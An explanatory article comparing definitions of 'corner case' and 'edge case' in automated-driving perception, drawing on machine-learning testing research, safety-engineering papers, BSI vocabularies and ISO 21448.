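# What counts as a corner case for perception in automated driving

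## Perception systems, testing and the two meanings of "corner case"

In automated driving, a corner case is roughly a situation that ordinary development and testing tend to overlook and that the vehicle's software may handle badly. Engineers disagree on a more exact definition. Some mean any input for which the software gives a wrong or unexpected output, even in an ordinary scene, while others mean a rare combination of conditions, regardless of how the software handles it. The difference matters a great deal for perception, the software that works out what is around the vehicle, because developers train it on examples and nobody can tell from its code which scenes it will get wrong.

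### From sensor data to a list of objects

A perception system uses data from cameras, lidar (which measures distances with laser light) and radar to detect the objects around the car, classify them and locate them. *A machine learning environment for evaluating autonomous driving software* (Hanhirova, Debner and colleagues, 2020) describes a deliberately simple driving system that uses only camera images. A neural network takes a frame of video and returns a class, a certainty and a bounding box (the rectangle that encloses the object in the image) for each object it detects. Another routine estimates the object's distance and direction from the size and position of the box. The last stage then sets the car's state to "safe to drive", "slow down" or "stop". If the network returns no box for a pedestrian, the later stages cannot respond to that pedestrian, and the car continues at its usual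 speed.

Such a system learns to recognise pedestrians from labelled images rather than from hand-written rules. People mark the objects in recorded images, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match these labels as closely as possible. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers, distinguish the training data from the validation data, which developers use to tune the learning procedure's settings, and from the test data, which they keep for checking the model.

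Developers commonly test a model on data held back from the collection used to train it, so the score measures how well the model handles similar data. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of safety methods for neural networks, describes the classical assumption behind this practice, that training and test data come from the same distribution. This assumption often fails in the real world, where the weather changes, a carmaker mounts a different camera, or the vehicle encounters a cycling race or a carnival.

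Even where the assumption holds, a model's accuracy on a test set barely reflects how it handles unusual scenes. If one image in 10,000 shows a pedestrian carrying a mattress, a test set of 10,000 images will contain one such image on average, and has about a 37 per cent chance of containing none. A model that failed on every such image would lose about a hundredth of a percentage point of accuracy. The model's own confidence is not a dependable warning either. Houben and colleagues report that image classifiers often give highly confident answers on data unlike anything in their training set.

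### A pedestrian detector at dusk

An invented example introduces the basic vocabulary of testing. A town runs a small driverless shuttle. Its operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its designers intend it to drive itself, including roads, weather and speeds. For this shuttle, that means town streets at up to 50 kilometres per hour, in daylight or dusk, wet or dry. At dusk, a woman in a dark coat steps off the kerb 20 metres ahead of the shuttle, and the pedestrian detector does not detect her.

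The ground truth is the correct description of that scene: one pedestrian, on the road, 20 metres away. A tester also needs a test oracle, which is the means of judging whether the detector's output is right. Here the oracle might be a rule that some box of the class "pedestrian" must overlap a hand-drawn box by at least half. If the woman had crossed at midnight, the missing box would still be a perception error, but the scene would lie outside the operational design domain, and the more pressing question would be why the shuttle was driving itself.

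A simulator provides the ground truth directly because it already holds the true position of every object. Hanhirova and colleagues' tool compares the simulator's state with the driving software's estimate and saves the history of both whenever they differ by more than a tolerance set by the tester. A clear example would be a collision in the simulator while the software's state is "safe to drive". Some tolerance is unavoidable because the software needs time to process each frame, so its estimate always describes a slightly earlier moment. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second.

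Recorded footage from real roads has no such built-in answers, and labelling all of it by hand is slow and expensive. Zhang and colleagues count this "oracle problem" among the key difficulties of testing learned software. One way around it is to use a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the output should or should not change when the input changes in a known way. They give the sine function as an example. Since sin(x) = sin(π − x), a program that returns different values for the two has a bug, and the tester doesn't need to know sin(x) to detect it. For the shuttle, a slight drop in image contrast should not make a pedestrian disappear from the output.

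### Corners and edges before machine learning

The term "corner case" predates its use in automated driving and comes from a geometric picture in which each operating condition of a machine is an axis with a minimum and a maximum. An edge case has one condition at its limit and the others at ordinary values, while a corner case has several conditions at their limits at once.

*Corner-Case Conditions Will Get You Every Time* (tomacadence, 2010) describes how a chip-verification engineer learned about corner cases. In 1979, as a summer intern at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, the writer demonstrated a program for entering and graphing tables to a group of senior engineers. One of them, Gordon Bell, asked for the maximum number of rows and columns, then told the intern to request a table with both. The program crashed because the intern had swapped the two limits in the code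 that checked the table's size. A very wide or very long table might have exposed the mistake on its own, so the bug was perhaps not a pure corner case.

Chip designers still work with corners in a fairly literal sense. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Taming Corner Explosion In Complex Chips*, a corner is the extreme of a parameter such as temperature or voltage. The difficulty comes when designers have to combine parameters. With ten parameters, there are 20 ways to push a single one to its minimum or maximum, but 1,024 (2^10) ways to push all ten. Makers of mobile and high-performance chips may check 300 or 400 corners before they approve a design.

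Software testers face the same multiplication. Lecture slides from Saarland University contrast boundary-value testing, which moves one input at a time through its boundary values while the others stay at normal values, with worst-case testing, which tries every combination. The slides suggest five values for each input: the minimum, just above it, a normal value, just below the maximum, and the maximum. With six inputs, boundary-value testing needs 25 tests and worst-case testing needs 15,625. Boundary-value testing relies on the assumption that a failure seldom requires two unusual inputs at once.

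This geometry fits street scenes badly. Clothing has no maximum the way speed does, and dusk is in the middle of the range between noon and midnight. Definitions in automated driving have therefore tended to use "rare" instead of "extreme". The British standards body BSI does this in its entry *Corner case* (2020), but keeps the old distinction between one parameter and several. The meaning of "edge case" has changed more, and some safety engineers now use the term for any rare situation that needs special attention in design.

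### Errors or combinations

Houben and colleagues distinguish two current meanings of "corner case". On the error-based definition, a corner case is an input on which the model's output is wrong or unexpected. On the combination-based definition, it is a rare combination of input conditions, each of which may be ordinary. They place Zhang and colleagues' survey, DeepXplore and DeepTest (two programs that generate test images), and a 2019 method by Jan-Aike Bolte and colleagues for finding corner cases in video under the error-based definition. They place Hanhirova and colleagues and a 2018 paper on safety arguments by Philip Koopman, Aaron Kane and Jen Black under the combination-based one. Their own project, KI Absicherung, a German research collaboration between carmakers, suppliers and research institutes, adopted the error-based definition. Because its wording covers "unexpected or incorrect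 behaviour", it includes results that a tester can call unexpected without ground truth, such as two models disagreeing about an image.

Hanhirova and colleagues use both meanings of "corner case". They define corner case behaviour by combination, as a situation outside the typical combination of a system's operating parameters, but add that in automated driving this typically means the machine learning is inadequate for the situation. Their tool selects scenes by error, saving a scene when the estimate and the ground truth disagree, however common the scene may be.

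Bolte's method is also hard to classify. Houben and colleagues summarise its corner cases as situations in which an object detector misses relevant objects at relevant locations. *A-Eye* (2022), a paper on generating corner cases in a driving simulator, quotes the definition as a "nonpredictable relevant object/class in relevant location", which concerns whether the object was predictable, not whether it was detected. The method predicts the next frame of a video and measures how much the real frame differs from the prediction, so a child running out from behind a van could score highly even if the object detector found the child immediately.

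Suppose the shuttle's detector misses a man in a pale shirt at noon on an empty, dry street. This is a corner case under the error-based definition, but under the combination-based definition it is an ordinary scene that has exposed a bug. Now suppose that at dusk, in the rain, a woman with an umbrella stands half behind a parked van, and the detector finds her. A tester using the combination-based definition has covered a corner case and can record a pass, while one using the error-based definition has found no corner case. Retraining can also remove an error-based corner case, and a new network can introduce others. Houben and colleagues point out that some types of corner case are specific to a network's architecture, which limits how far findings about one model apply to another.

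The definition of "corner case" determines whether testers look for one model's failures or for situations they can describe before running any model. It also determines when they can stop. Testers can finish a finite list of combinations, but when they stop finding a model's failures, they may have searched poorly.

The KI Absicherung researchers define corner cases by errors and acknowledge that rarity "does not necessarily characterize corner cases". But they expect rare inputs to be a good place to look for them, and they suggest searching with a generator that picks promising combinations of extreme values. *A Semi-Automated Corner Case Detection and Evaluation Pipeline* (2023) goes further and treats corner cases as situations that are rare and potentially challenging for the network. It extends the project's ontology, a structured vocabulary for describing scenes. Experts describe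 the corner cases, software picks out matching scenes from existing datasets, and the detection networks then run on those scenes, so a scene can enter the collection before anyone knows whether a network fails on it.

Other researchers have not agreed on a definition either. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) found that there were still no generally accepted definitions. *ExceptionDrive* (2026), a benchmark for driving planners, still used the term broadly, to cover sensor shifts, unusual objects, rare scene arrangements and dangerous interactions between road users.

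### Rare on the road, rare in the data, rare together

Much of the confusion comes from the word "rare", which writers on corner cases use for at least three different things.

A scene, such as an overturned lorry, may be rare in traffic. This rarity is measured by how often vehicles encounter the scene per hour or per kilometre driven, and it depends on where they drive. Snow on the road is routine in Oslo for part of the year but rare in Seville.

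Rarity in the training data depends on what the developers collected. If the shuttle's developers recorded all their footage between ten in the morning and four in the afternoon, dusk is rare in their data although it comes every evening. If they rendered thousands of overturned lorries in a simulator, overturned lorries would be common in the data but still rare on the road. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Koerner and Günnemann, 2025) builds on this sense and places corner cases in the low-density regions of the training distribution, meaning the kinds of scene with few or no examples in the training set. Developers can therefore eliminate a corner case by adding data, even if the traffic doesn't change. *A-Eye* reaches a similar definition from the old engineering sense. It starts from situations "outside the normal operating parameters" and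 explains that, in machine learning, these are situations or objects that were not in the training data.

A corner case can also be a rare combination of ordinary conditions. Suppose that, in the shuttle's town, one pedestrian encounter in ten happens at dusk and one in ten in the rain, that one pedestrian in twenty carries an open umbrella, and that one in twenty stands partly behind a parked vehicle. If these conditions were independent, all four would coincide in one encounter in 40,000. But people open umbrellas when it rains, and if they do so only then, the figure becomes one in 4,000. A tester who multiplies separate frequencies can therefore be badly wrong about which combinations are rare. Every scene also becomes a rare combination if it is described in enough detail, down to the colour of the umbrella and the make of the van. A definition based on combinations therefore needs a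 fixed list of the conditions that count.

Published definitions often combine these senses. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) covers data that occur infrequently or represent a critical situation, and adds that datasets contain little or none of it. This definition mixes frequency, danger and gaps in the data, though a child running into the road is critical without being especially rare. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), which reports what practitioners and researchers say they lack, defines corner cases as extreme or rare scenarios in which the system may make wrong decisions. In its follow-up, 58.9 per cent of responses mentioned too little diversity in the available corner cases. Without mentioning a detector failure, one respondent asked for a car at high speed in heavy fog at night with a black animal suddenly crossing the road, and another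 asked for pedestrians stepping out in a blizzard.

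## How machine-learning researchers define a corner case

Machine-learning researchers often define a corner case in one way and then count something else. They may define it as a rare condition in a paper's introduction but count wrong outputs in the experiment, which are easier to count. To compare two papers' results, a reader has to know both how each paper defines a corner case and what the researchers counted.

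### Rare conditions in the definition, errors in the count

Hanhirova and colleagues, whose tool runs on the open-source driving simulator CARLA, define corner cases by their "combination of operating parameters" but select them based on errors. The phrase first refers to the conditions under which the car drives, but in the description of the tool it refers to the values that the tool compares, such as where the software has placed an object and whether it has set the car's state to "safe to drive".

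The researchers don't steer their search towards rare scenes either. They call it "fundamentally a random process", in which driving software moves cars around a virtual world and they try to gather as many kilometres as they can. Unless a tester sets up strange traffic or weather, most of that driving will be ordinary, and many of the saved scenes may be too.

A mismatch can also come from processing delays rather than from the scene, and Hanhirova and colleagues suggest using the tool to catch such timing faults. They estimate that basic driving needs at least about ten camera frames per second. When they ran the whole system on a single computer, one machine kept every car above that rate with up to nine cars, and a machine with a faster graphics card did so with up to eleven. If a tester adds a few more cars, an overloaded processor could cause some of the "corner cases" recorded.

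Researchers also disagree about how to classify the test generator DeepXplore. Rösch, Heidecker and colleagues (2022), in *Space, Time, and Interaction*, list it among test programs that use the combination-based definition, whereas Houben and colleagues place it under the error-based one. DeepXplore's developers presented it as a way to expose errors on rare inputs, which may be why Rösch and colleagues classify it as they do. But the program counts an altered image as a corner case when three networks disagree about its label. If the image has one correct label, at least one network must be wrong, so every corner case the program counts involves an error, however common the scene. Rösch and colleagues add that such programs look for inputs on which a network is "indecisive". Indecision is a third criterion, because three networks can each be certain and still disagree.

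### Corner cases as bugs

In their survey, Zhang and colleagues define the testing of machine-learning systems as the search for differences between what a system does and what it should do. The definition does not mention rarity, so a difference in an everyday scene counts as much as one in a blizzard. It covers testing in general, but it leads naturally to the error-based view of corner cases.

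The hard part is deciding what the system should do. A payroll program usually has written requirements, but much of what a pedestrian detector is required to do is implicit in the labels on its training images, and those labels depend on how somebody decided to handle awkward cases. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) presents an ontology of corner cases and includes people on a billboard among its examples. If a detector draws a pedestrian box around a printed figure, a tester can't call the box right or wrong until someone has decided how to label pictures of people.

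Ouyang, Sanz Marco and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Case Data Description and Detection*, compare corner cases to software bugs. Just as a programmer patches a bug, the developer of a neural network adds the misjudged data to the training set and retrains the network. However, their introduction relies on rarity. They attribute a collision between a Tesla and a trailer to the trailer's white colour against a brightly lit sky and its high ride height. This is nearly a textbook example of the combination-based definition, because white trailers, bright skies and high trailers are individually common.

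Their formal definition covers more than the images a network misclassifies. The set of corner cases is {x : DL(x + perturbation) ≠ label(x)}, where DL is the network's output and the perturbation is a change to the image no larger than a small limit ε. Their diagram of the set includes correctly classified data close to the boundary between two classes, so an image evidently qualifies if even one such change would cause an error. A handwritten 4 that the network reads correctly, but would read as a 9 after a slight smudge, is therefore a corner case. The choice of ε matters because a large ε would make almost any image a corner case.

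In the experiments, Ouyang and colleagues narrow the set again. They explain that not every corner case is detectable and count only the images that the network misclassifies. Their first network correctly classifies 99.17 per cent of the 10,000 test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, leaving 83 corner cases. A second network, which sorts photographs of metal castings into sound and defective parts, correctly classifies 97.90 per cent of 715 test images, leaving 15 corner cases.

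They then try to identify these images with a score called surprise adequacy. For each test image, they record how strongly the network's units respond and find the training image of the same class with the most similar responses. They divide the distance to that neighbour by the distance between the neighbour and the closest training image of any other class. A high ratio means that the trained network's responses to the image are far from those for its own class, relative to the gap between classes. In their preferred version, they measure both distances from the test image and replace the single neighbours with the average of a small group.

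The score works well on both tasks. Given a random pair of digit images, one misclassified and one correctly classified, the original score ranks the misclassified one higher about 98 per cent of the time, and the preferred version more than 99 per cent. For the castings, the figure is 80 per cent with the original score and 99 per cent with the preferred version, though there were only 15 errors. The score depends on the responses of the same network that makes the mistakes, and Ouyang and colleagues modified the score specifically to pick up images near the boundary between classes, where mistakes are likely. The results therefore can't show on their own that unusual images cause errors.

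Another of their tests shows that an error-based corner case can look ordinary to a person. They altered the digits with four known attacks, which compute changes that are too small for people to notice but can mislead a network. Every image that the network then misread counted as a corner case, even if a person would see a neatly written 7.

### A relevant object in a relevant location

Bolte, Bär and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving*, set three conditions in the definition that *A-Eye* quotes: the object must be relevant, its location must be relevant, and a modern autonomous driving system must be unable to predict it. An aircraft that suddenly appears in the sky may be unpredictable, but it is rarely relevant to driving. A pedestrian is relevant, but one who behaves erratically far from the car and its path is not in a relevant location. They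 also exclude dangerous situations that the system can predict, reasoning that it will then take suitable action. This assumption is generous, because a car can predict a collision and still be unable to stop in time on a wet road.

Their detector has a part for each condition. A segmentation network assigns every pixel of a video frame to one of 19 classes, such as road, building, person or car. Eight classes of movable things count as relevant: persons, riders, cars, trucks, buses, trains, motorcycles and bicycles. A separate network predicts the current frame from the preceding ones. The detector subtracts the real frame from the prediction to get an error for each pixel, then sets the error to zero for pixels outside the relevant classes.

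For location, Bolte and colleagues use a pixel's height in the image as a rough substitute for distance. They square each remaining error and multiply it by 1 − h/(H − 1), where h is the pixel's row counted from the bottom and H is the number of rows. An error in the bottom row gets full weight, one halfway up gets about half, and one in the top row gets none. The weight does not depend on how far left or right an object is. Errors on a cyclist waiting safely at the side of the road can therefore count as much as errors on one directly ahead, although the definition is about objects near the car's future path. Bolte and colleagues say that a real system would typically use lidar to measure distance.

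The detector adds up the weighted errors for each frame and rescales the totals to run from 0 to 1. When it processes a finished recording, it can set the lowest total in that recording to 0 and the highest to 1. Some frame then always scores 1, even if the most unusual event in the video is a van pulling out, and a frame that scores 0.8 in one video may have a smaller total error than a frame that scores 0.3 in another. The number of corner cases also depends on the threshold the user chooses. The method can therefore help someone find the hundred most interesting frames from a week of driving, but it gives no absolute count of corner cases.

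Bolte and colleagues knew of no dataset with labelled corner cases, so they could not measure how often the detector misses one or raises a false alarm. Instead, they show its results on a demonstration video from Stuttgart. The detector gives its highest score to a woman who suddenly crosses the street in a bend. Two everyday situations also stand out, one in which a car ahead turns right while the recording car moves left to pass it, and one in which an oncoming car comes close.

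In one respect, the method is closer to the data-based definition than to the error-based or combination-based one. Bolte and colleagues trained the frame predictor on two short demonstration videos and tested it on a third, so what counts as unpredictable depends heavily on what those two videos show. The method doesn't fit the error-based definition neatly because the error it measures belongs to the frame predictor, which isn't the network that finds pedestrians and isn't much like "a modern autonomous driving system". It doesn't fit the combination-based definition neatly either, because it uses no list of conditions and so has nothing to combine.

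The detector can also overlook the failures that the error-based definition is meant to catch. If the segmentation network mistakes a pedestrian for part of the road, the detector sets the errors on those pixels to zero, which lowers the corner case score. The same problem arises with lost cargo, which none of the 19 classes covers. Bolte and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They note that a network will assign even an unknown object to one of its known classes, and they leave the remedy to a future component. Houben and colleagues summarise the method using the case of an object detector that misses relevant objects, but the method may fail to flag that case.

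What counts as "relevant" or "unpredictable" also depends on what the system is used for. *Exploring ML testing in practice* (2022) describes a review of testing research that included practitioners from the camera maker Axis Communications. For a camera that counts people, they saw little need to search for very rare cases and preferred a broader definition that includes any underrepresented scenario. For a security camera, a person who moves strangely to avoid detection would be a critical case.

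Rösch and colleagues include relevance in their own definition, which concerns the paths that road users take rather than camera images. In one of their examples, a pedestrian stops in the middle of the road to tie her shoes. Her path is useful for training a model to predict how pedestrians move, whether or not a car is near, but it matters for safe driving only once a vehicle is close enough for the two to affect each other. The dataset may even contain many kneeling pedestrians but none in the middle of a road, so that only the combination is rare. In another example, a car runs a red light. Only the state of the traffic light makes this a corner case, so a tester who searches the paths alone for outliers would never find it, because the car's path looks the same as that of a car crossing on green.

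### Sorting corner cases by cause

Bolte's definition offers no categories, and later researchers supplied them. Jasmin Breitenstein, who worked at the same institute in Braunschweig, published a taxonomy of corner cases for cameras with colleagues in 2020. They extended it in 2021 in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*. It has five levels:

- The pixel level covers faults in the image itself, such as dead pixels or glare at the end of a tunnel.
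- The domain level covers a change in the general surroundings, as when a car from continental Europe arrives in Britain and everyone is driving on the left.
- The object level covers things that the system doesn't know, such as a bear in a residential street.
- The scene level covers known things in unusual places or numbers, such as a fallen tree on the road or a crowd of demonstrators.
- The scenario level covers events that unfold over a series of images, such as a person stepping out from behind a parked construction trailer.

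The cases are in order of how difficult they should be to detect in theory, from easiest to hardest, not how dangerous they are or how likely a perception network is to get them wrong. The 2021 paper describes its examples as close to stage directions that a team could follow to record corner cases.

*An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (Heidecker et al., 2021) reorganises the levels into layers and adds radar and lidar. Its sensor layer separates hardware faults, such as a dead pixel in a camera or low voltage in a radar, from physical disturbances, such as dirt on a lens or radar interference. The paper also adds a method layer for corner cases that come from the learning method or the distribution of the data. The table gives an example for each layer, using the invented shuttle whose developers recorded no footage at dusk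 for the method layer.

| Layer | Where the cause lies | Example | Must the model fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | In the measuring device or something that disturbs it | The camera has dead pixels after a fall | No |
| Content | In the place, the weather or the objects present | A bear stands in a residential street | No |
| Temporal | In the way events unfold | A person steps out from behind a parked trailer | No |
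| Method | In the model or the data it learned from | A detector without dusk footage misses a woman at dusk | Usually |

The last column shows how the taxonomies bear on the dispute. For the sensor, content and temporal layers, an observer can classify a scene without running any model. Breitenstein and colleagues (2023), in *What Does Really Count*, accordingly call the cases in the 2020 taxonomy external, meaning that they occur in the real world. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* warns that conventional methods are "often not able to detect them", but this is a prediction and not a condition for being a corner case, so a bear that the network detects immediately is still an object-level corner case.

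The method layer is closer to the error-based definition. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* explains that such cases arise when a model reaches its limits, for instance when it fails because its training data were incomplete. Heidecker and colleagues refer to uncertainty, a slightly weaker condition because a model can be unsure and still give the right answer. The taxonomy therefore includes both sides of the disagreement, since people can list cases for three of its layers by describing the world, while cases in the fourth depend on the model.

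Sorting by cause also means that one event can belong to two layers. The woman whom the shuttle fails to detect at dusk belongs to the content layer, because the time of day has changed, and to the method layer, because the developers' footage did not cover that situation. Two teams could count the same failure under different headings, or count it twice.

The examples don't always match the taxonomy's definition. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* adopts Bolte's wording about an unpredictable relevant object, but one of its examples, a dead pixel, isn't an object on the road. The paper also describes corner cases as unexpected and unknown situations, yet includes a category of "risky scenarios" that it labels as known. One of these is overtaking a cyclist on a street without a cycle lane. This is reasonable to test, but it is neither rare nor unexpected, and it counts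 as a corner case whether or not a network fails on it.

A taxonomy of causes gives testers a description they can reuse, which a search for errors does not. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* sketches entries that a computer could read. An entry for glare records a low winter sun over the road, poor visibility, an oncoming vehicle, and a pedestrian ahead crossing from left to right. A simulator could vary each of these. A tester could use the entry to stage the scene, but couldn't tell from it whether the detector would fail. The same paper points out that programs such as DeepXplore can create corner cases automatically but can't describe them. A tester who uses DeepXplore gets an image on which networks disagree, without learning which feature of the scene caused the disagreement.

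### Difficult for people or for machines

Schmidt, who works at BMW, and his colleagues object that the examples in these taxonomies come from situations that people find difficult. Their best evidence is the rush-hour traffic jam, which *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* classes as a scene-level anomaly because it contains known objects in unusual numbers. Schmidt and colleagues observed in 2025 that the Level 3 systems from BMW and Daimler, which drive the car themselves under set conditions while a person stays ready to take over, operated only in traffic jams. For those systems, a jam was the normal case and an open road was outside the operational design domain.

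The objection is sound for the traffic jam, but less so for the whole list. Several of the examples follow the data-based definition because they mention what the system has learned. One describes a level crossing that the perception algorithm "has not seen" before, and another describes a car driving in the countryside after training only on city images. The description of the jam omits the training data. A jam may well be unusual for a network that has learned only from free-flowing traffic, so the category can be kept even if this example is rejected.

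A tester who works only from a list of situations that people find difficult can spend effort on scenes that the network handles easily and miss some that it gets wrong. Driving on the left worries a visitor from France, but it may hardly affect a detector that only has to draw boxes around cars. Conversely, someone compiling such a list would never think of the imperceptible changes that mislead Ouyang and colleagues' digit network.

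Schmidt and colleagues map the old levels onto their own data-based definition. They class glare, fog and dead pixels as shifts in the appearance of the input, and a bear as new content. Known objects in odd places fit less easily. They write that a fallen tree or a similar object acts like an unknown one if the model relies on location, and is not a corner case if it doesn't. Their answer here depends on the model, although they criticize a rival definition for depending too much on the specific model.

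They also exclude a group of familiar examples from perception. They treat a pedestrian who jumps out from behind a parked car as a known risk. While the person is hidden, the current image contains nothing for a detector to find, so the vehicle has to infer the danger from earlier images or prior knowledge. Their remedy is to drive slowly near parked cars, since children can appear.

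## How safety engineers and standards define a corner case

Safety engineers care about a wrong output mainly when it can lead to an injury. If a detector labels a parked van as a lorry and the car stops behind it anyway, a machine-learning researcher would count an error that a safety engineer may not need to fix. Some safety engineers therefore use "corner case" only for a combination of conditions, and use another term, usually "edge case" or "triggering condition", for whatever makes the vehicle behave incorrectly.

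### Why only some corner cases are edge cases

*Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) defines a corner case as a combination of normal operating parameters. Houben and colleagues place the paper under the combination-based definition. It also defines an edge case as a rare situation that the vehicle will handle safely only if the designers have specifically provided for it.

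Their example of a corner case is an icy road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. Designers should expect each of these conditions, though the combination may be rare. Whether the scene is also an edge case depends on the vehicle. The scene isn't an edge case if the vehicle copes without special design work, but it is if the combination has an effect that the separate conditions lack. For example, the low sun could reflect off the ice into the camera, and the glare could hide the pedestrian. A team could pass tests of low sun on dry roads and of ice under cloud without discovering this problem.

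Koopman, Kane and Black count a corner case as an edge case only if it is infrequent and the combination also brings something new. If the same conditions coincided every winter morning on the test route, the engineers would run into the problem during development. By "rare", Koopman and his colleagues mean roughly that a full fleet will encounter the situation often enough to cause trouble, although the designers have not provided for it. If a situation arises once in a million kilometres, ten test cars that each drive 50,000 kilometres a year would encounter it about once in two years, while a fleet of 10,000 would encounter it about ten times a week.

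A situation is by definition no longer an edge case once engineers have identified it and dealt with it. Two teams with identical cars can also have different edge cases, depending on where and in which season they tested and which corner cases appeared in their training data.

Some edge cases, such as a unique road sign or an unexpected kind of animal on a motorway, involve no combination. Another of the paper's examples is a light haze that a person would find unremarkable but that makes perception fail. This fits the definition badly, because light haze is common in many places. The paper also explains that a situation is an edge case because it unexpectedly activates a defect in the requirements, the design or the implementation. That is close to the error-based definition of a corner case, so the disagreement is partly about names. The KI Absicherung researchers would call a perception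 failure in light haze a corner case, while Koopman, Kane and Black would call it an edge case but not a corner case.

They recommend testing essentially all corner cases to find the ones that are also edge cases, but they acknowledge that this will miss situations that look ordinary to a human test designer. They also warn against treating edge cases as independent random events. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so a blizzard or an evening of Halloween costumes can expose the same defect in many cars before anyone can fix it.

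### Any mistake as an edge case

By 2026, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman was defining edge cases as things "under-represented (or entirely missing) in the training data". This is nearly the same as the data-based definition of a corner case. High-visibility vests, for instance, are edge cases if the developers' recording routes avoided construction sites. Koopman's team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its developers had not trained it in rain or near construction.

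An edge case in this sense can lie between familiar situations. Koopman imagines a model trained on dry roads and on wet roads. A frozen road is far from both groups, but a damp road after the rain has stopped lies between them, and the model may treat it as completely dry or completely wet. A combination of familiar things can also be new. If a person rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any good training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but it may not contain enough examples of these two arrangements for a model to tell them apart.

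The essay mentions "corner case" only in a footnote, as a similar term for two or more values that are each an edge case at the same time. This is closer to the chip designers' old meaning than to Koopman's own 2019 definition, in which each value is normal on its own.

Koopman then goes further, claiming that unless the equipment is defective, a vehicle that makes a mistake "has by definition encountered an edge case", meaning something it was under-trained on. Taken literally, this makes the term circular. Suppose the shuttle's detector misses the man in the pale shirt at noon, and the developers find 40,000 similar pedestrians in the training images. They might reasonably look for another cause, such as bad labels or a network too small for the task. On Koopman's wording, the miss itself shows that 40,000 examples were too few, and no count could show otherwise. Explaining the miss as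 an edge case would therefore add little to the fact that it happened.

Every such mistake reveals an edge case, but a vehicle may still handle an under-represented situation correctly. Koopman's edge cases therefore include gaps in the data that have not yet caused a mistake, so the definition is not completely circular.

A tester can also remove the circularity by measuring under-representation before looking at the errors. The shuttle's developers could decide in advance that any combination of lighting, weather and clothing with fewer than 500 training images counts as an edge case. They could then check whether the detector misses more people in those combinations than elsewhere. The results could then contradict the claim that mistakes come from sparse training data.

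Koopman reports that retraining on an edge case may not fix it, which counts against a simple version of that claim. The example is a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo's robotaxis learn to stop for school buses. Koopman speculates that bad habits are hard to remove with end-to-end learning, in which one learned system covers the whole path from sensor data to driving. If so, a shortage of examples is at most part of the explanation. Koopman accepts in another footnote that some readers might object to the claim, but takes their objection to be about whether better training is possible.

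Defining every mistake without an equipment defect as an edge case works better as a rule about responsibility than as a guide to testing. Koopman complains that "edge case" has become a public relations excuse, used to suggest that an embarrassing incident was too unusual to matter. Under this definition, calling a mistake an edge case no longer excuses it. But the definition doesn't help a tester choose the next scene, because it applies only after a mistake has happened.

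### How BSI took the system out of its definition

BSI moved in the opposite direction during 2020, from a definition that depended on the vehicle to one that a tester can apply without it. In January, it defined a corner case as a scenario with two or more independent values that the system can handle separately but that together form a rare condition that "challenges its capabilities". To apply this to the woman with the umbrella, a tester would have to know that the shuttle can handle dusk, rain and a half-hidden pedestrian separately but has trouble with all three together. A detector could be challenged and still find her, late or with low certainty, but the definition doesn't specify how to measure difficulty.

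The second version no longer mentioned the system and defined a corner case as a "rare but plausible combination of independent parameter values within a scenario". BSI's online entry dates this version to June 2020, although its later documents give May. The third version, in October, specified "two or more" values, as the January wording had. The definition of "edge case" changed in the same way. The first version, *Connected and automated vehicles* (Reed, 2020), defined it as a scenario in which extreme or rare conditions challenge the system. It was then redefined as a single rare but plausible value, whatever the system does.

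Suppose the town tries a second shuttle with a thermal camera, which picks up body heat, and this shuttle has no trouble with the woman at dusk. She is then a corner case for only the first shuttle under the January wording, but for both under the October wording. With the October wording, the town could include her in a list of tests before either shuttle arrived. A regulator who wants one list for every manufacturer needs a definition like October's.

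Version 4, *Connected and automated vehicles* (edited by Reed, 2022), and version 5, BSI's *Connected and automated mobility* (2023), kept the October wording. In both, the definition of "corner case" slightly contradicts a note under "edge case". The definition requires the combination to be rare, while the note describes a corner case as a combination of rare values, which is narrower. Dusk, rain and an umbrella can make a rare combination although none of them is rare, so the scene fits the definition but not the note. Any scene that fits the note also fits the definition, because a combination is never more frequent than its rarest part.

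The word "independent" causes another difficulty because it can be read in two ways. Rain and umbrellas go together, so they aren't independent in the statistical sense, but they do qualify if the word means only that a tester can set each value separately. The second reading suits simulation better, where a tester can easily put an open umbrella under a clear sky, but the definition then relies mainly on the word "plausible" to exclude silly combinations.

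BSI's vocabulary has less authority than a British Standard, as its forewords show. In the first foreword, BSI warned that the definitions were "not intended to be relied upon for any purpose". BSI withdrew version 5, *Connected and automated mobility. Vocabulary* (2023), on 28 March 2025, according to its catalogue. The sixth version, *Connected and automated mobility (CAM) vocabulary*, has 131 terms and takes account of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

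### Triggering conditions

The international standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers dangers that arise even though nothing in the vehicle has broken, for instance because a sensor or an algorithm isn't good enough for the situation. A separate series, ISO 26262, covers faults in the electronics. ISO 21448 defines 34 terms, but neither "corner case" nor "edge case" is among them. The nearest is "triggering condition", a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour, or to a failure to deal with foreseeable misuse.

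The standard's example is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is the circumstance that leads to the misidentification. The system also has a weakness, which ISO calls a functional insufficiency, such as low perception accuracy. Hazardous behaviour requires both, so engineers can either improve the perception or restrict where the system operates so that it no longer encounters the condition.

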